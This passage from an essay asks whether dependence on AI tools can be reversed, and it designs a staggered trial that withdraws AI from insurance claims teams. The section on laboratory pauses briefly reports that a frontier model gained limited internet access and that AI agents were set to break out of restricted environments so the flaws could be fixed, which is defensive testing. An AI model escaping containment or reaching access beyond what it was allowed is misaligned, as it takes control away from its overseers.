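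Few users would have returned to writing code by hand even if OpenAI had withdrawn its models from Cursor. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI is leaving Cursor in November* (2026) listed three options for them, all involving AI: paying OpenAI directly for access, installing OpenAI's own coding extension, or choosing another company's model. Michael Truell, one of Cursor's founders, said that OpenAI's models served only about 5% of user traffic, according to The Indian Express' *The SpaceX-Cursor acquisition just cost developers access to OpenAI's models* (2026). Engadget's *OpenAI will pull its models from Cursor due to SpaceXAI acquisition* (2026) reported that a co-founder of Anthropic had promised more computing capacity for Claude in Cursor.

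Because AI suppliers compete, a firm that loses access to one model can usually switch to another. This makes it safer to rely on AI, but it also means the firm rarely finds out whether its staff could work without it.

Users lost access to Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 soon after its launch in June 2026, and a government order that year required US federal agencies to stop using the company's models. Nobody appears to have published measurements of how either change affected people's work.

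Fable's users had little time to come to rely on it and could presumably return to what they had used a few weeks earlier. The federal order targeted one supplier, so an agency could comply by switching to another company's AI. To use the order as a test of reversibility, researchers would need to know which tasks each agency moved to another model, which it gave back to staff and which it stopped doing.

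### The laboratories' own pauses

OpenAI's staff lost some of their own tools in September 2026. The company paused training of its most capable models after one of them gained limited access to the internet. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* reported that the pause also covered "internal inference", or running the models inside the company. NDTV's *OpenAI Resumes Training AI Models Without Internet After Cyber Incidents* (2026) also reported that staff had resumed using them. Training and internal use restarted on 1 October, and OpenAI disclosed this on 23 October.

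The pause could have been informative, because OpenAI had announced its automated research intern earlier that month and few organisations had delegated as much to AI. But the company does not seem to have published figures on what its researchers produced during the pause. Any fall in their output would also be hard to interpret, because researchers who study new training runs have less to do when training stops.

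OpenAI mostly waited while its frontier AI training was paused, but it relied partly on AI for the security work that allowed training to resume. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reported that the company had teams of AI agents try to break out of its restricted environments. The agents found previously unknown flaws, which OpenAI fixed before it resumed training.

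Anthropic paused its riskier training for several weeks that summer, but the pause is even less useful as a test because stopping training does not take away the models that staff already use.

### A trial with staggered withdrawals

None of these episodes lasted long enough, removed enough AI or produced good enough records to test for a ratchet. An employer could run a better test by deliberately withdrawing the tools.

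Suppose a large insurer has 42 claims teams that use AI. Half began using it about six months ago and half about three years ago. The insurer randomly chooses 36 teams, 18 from each half, to lose all their AI systems for six weeks. Six of the 36 begin their six weeks each month, in random order. The six teams not chosen keep their AI throughout.

Staggering the withdrawal dates helps separate the effect of losing AI from the effects of other events at the time. Italy's block began just before Easter, so Kreitmeir and Raschky had to leave out the holiday and check that it had not distorted their results. In the insurer's trial, a bad month for claims would affect both teams with AI and teams without it. The comparison group would be the teams that have yet to lose AI and the six that never lose it. Teams that have already been through a withdrawal would be less suitable, because six weeks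 of practice without AI may have changed how they work.

The insurer should assign claims to teams at random from a shared queue, so that nobody can put the hard ones aside. It should count output per hour worked, because overtime would otherwise hide part of the drop. Independent reviewers could measure quality by rechecking a sample of decisions without knowing which teams had AI, and the insurer could plant errors to test whether handlers still catch bad claims.

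Recovery should mean returning to the standard a team reached before it had AI, because if the AI is any good, even skilled people will perform worse without it.

In the following invented example, every handler processed 20 claims a day before AI and 30 with it, and managed 12 on the first day after losing it. The gap between 12 and 20 then shrinks by half every h weeks, so output after t weeks is:

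output = 20 − 8 × 2^(−t/h)

For teams that have delegated for six months, h is 2. For teams that have delegated for three years, h is also 2 if delegation is reversible, but 8 if there is a ratchet.

| Claims per handler per day (invented) | Six months of delegation | Three years, reversible | Three years, ratchet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before AI | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| With AI | 30 | 30 | 30 |
| First day without AI | 12 | 12 | 12 |
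| After four working days | 13.9 | 13.9 | 12.5 |
| After two weeks | 16 | 16 | 13.3 |
| After six weeks | 19 | 19 | 15.2 |
| Time to reach 19 a day | 6 weeks | 6 weeks | 24 weeks |

All the teams lose 60% of their output on the first day, so only the recovery time distinguishes the two accounts. If the ratchet account is correct, teams that have delegated for three years take four times as long to recover as teams that started more recently.

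Slow recovery also means that more work is lost when the tools are withdrawn. A handler who recovers quickly falls a total of about 115 claims short of the old pace of 20 a day, or about six days' work, while one who recovers slowly falls about 460 short, or 23 days' work.

The example also shows why a trial needs weeks rather than days. Suppose the standard deviation of team averages, σ, is four claims a day. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference d between newer and older teams, the insurer would need roughly this many teams of each kind:

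n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × σ² ÷ d²

After six weeks the difference is about 3.8 claims a day, and 18 teams of each kind are enough to detect it. After four working days the difference is only 1.4 claims a day, and the insurer would need nearly 130 teams of each kind. A trial as short as the Korean diary study could miss a strong ratchet unless it included very many teams.

### Explaining a slow recovery

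Random assignment shows what withdrawal does to each kind of team, but it does not prove that longer delegation caused a slower recovery. Teams that adopted AI three years ago may have been the most enthusiastic, or had the simplest claims. An insurer that has not yet introduced a system could avoid this problem by choosing at random which teams get it first, then running the withdrawal trial some years later. One that already uses AI everywhere could compare teams' records from before adoption, though this would not account for every difference.

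The insurer should also record which handlers did the job before the AI was introduced. If those handlers recover quickly and newer colleagues don't, the older teams may be slow only because they contain more people who never learned the work.

Some delays may come from missing software. If the insurer has shut down the systems its handlers used before AI, they will struggle however much they remember. The insurer should restore those systems before the trial begins and record the expense as a separate item in the cost of reversal.

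Teams may also recover by getting help from colleagues who still have AI, or by borrowing an expert from another office. This would make recovery look easier than it would be if the whole company lost its AI at once. The insurer could limit this effect by withdrawing AI from whole offices instead of from teams that sit together, and by recording who helped whom.

### Teams that prepare

A team that knows when it will lose the AI can practise working without it, write down what it normally handles and clear the queue. Its first day without AI would look better than it would after a sudden failure. Preparation also lowers output before the withdrawal if it takes up working hours, or raises it if people rush to finish claims early. The insurer should therefore compare performance during the withdrawal with performance well before the announcement.

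Letting teams prepare can be realistic, since a company that decided to take work back from AI would normally plan the change. The insurer could give half the teams a month's notice and tell the others only that they will lose AI at some point during the trial. The teams with notice would show the effects of a planned reversal, and the others would show the effects of a supplier failure. The difference between them would show how much of the loss a month of preparation can prevent.

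### Cost and consent

The trial would be expensive. Over six weeks, even a handler who recovers quickly would process about 400 fewer claims than with AI. With ten handlers in each of the 36 teams, the insurer would fall at least 144,000 claims behind, and would have to hire temporary staff or make customers wait. It could shrink the backlog by withdrawing AI from only one type of claim, but handlers would keep using AI for the rest, as the Polish doctors did, which might slow their recovery.

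Companies could test the effects of withdrawal more cheaply when they change AI suppliers. An insurer replacing one AI system with another could move its teams across in random order, leaving each team without either system for six weeks. Staff would face some disruption anyway, and the old contract would not need to continue during the gap.

Customers would bear some of the risk without having agreed to it. A slow or mistaken decision could leave someone unable to repair a house or pay for treatment, so the insurer should begin with small, routine claims and set a limit on delays and errors. If a team exceeds the limit, the insurer should restore its AI at once. The researchers should keep that team in the results and record that it had not recovered when its trial ended, because dropping it would remove the clearest evidence of dependence.

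Staff need protection too, because the trial may reveal that some of them can't do their jobs without the tools. The insurer would have to promise not to use individual results to decide pay or dismissals, or staff would have a strong reason to cheat. Italy's experience suggests that some would try to get round the block anyway. The insurer could block AI services on its own network and survey staff anonymously about whether they had used AI on their phones.

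Oh and colleagues let participants leave their study at any time, and the insurer should offer its staff the same choice. The results should include those who leave. If a third of the handlers in the older teams ask for their AI back in the first week and hardly anyone in the newer teams does, that difference may be more revealing than the output of those who stay.
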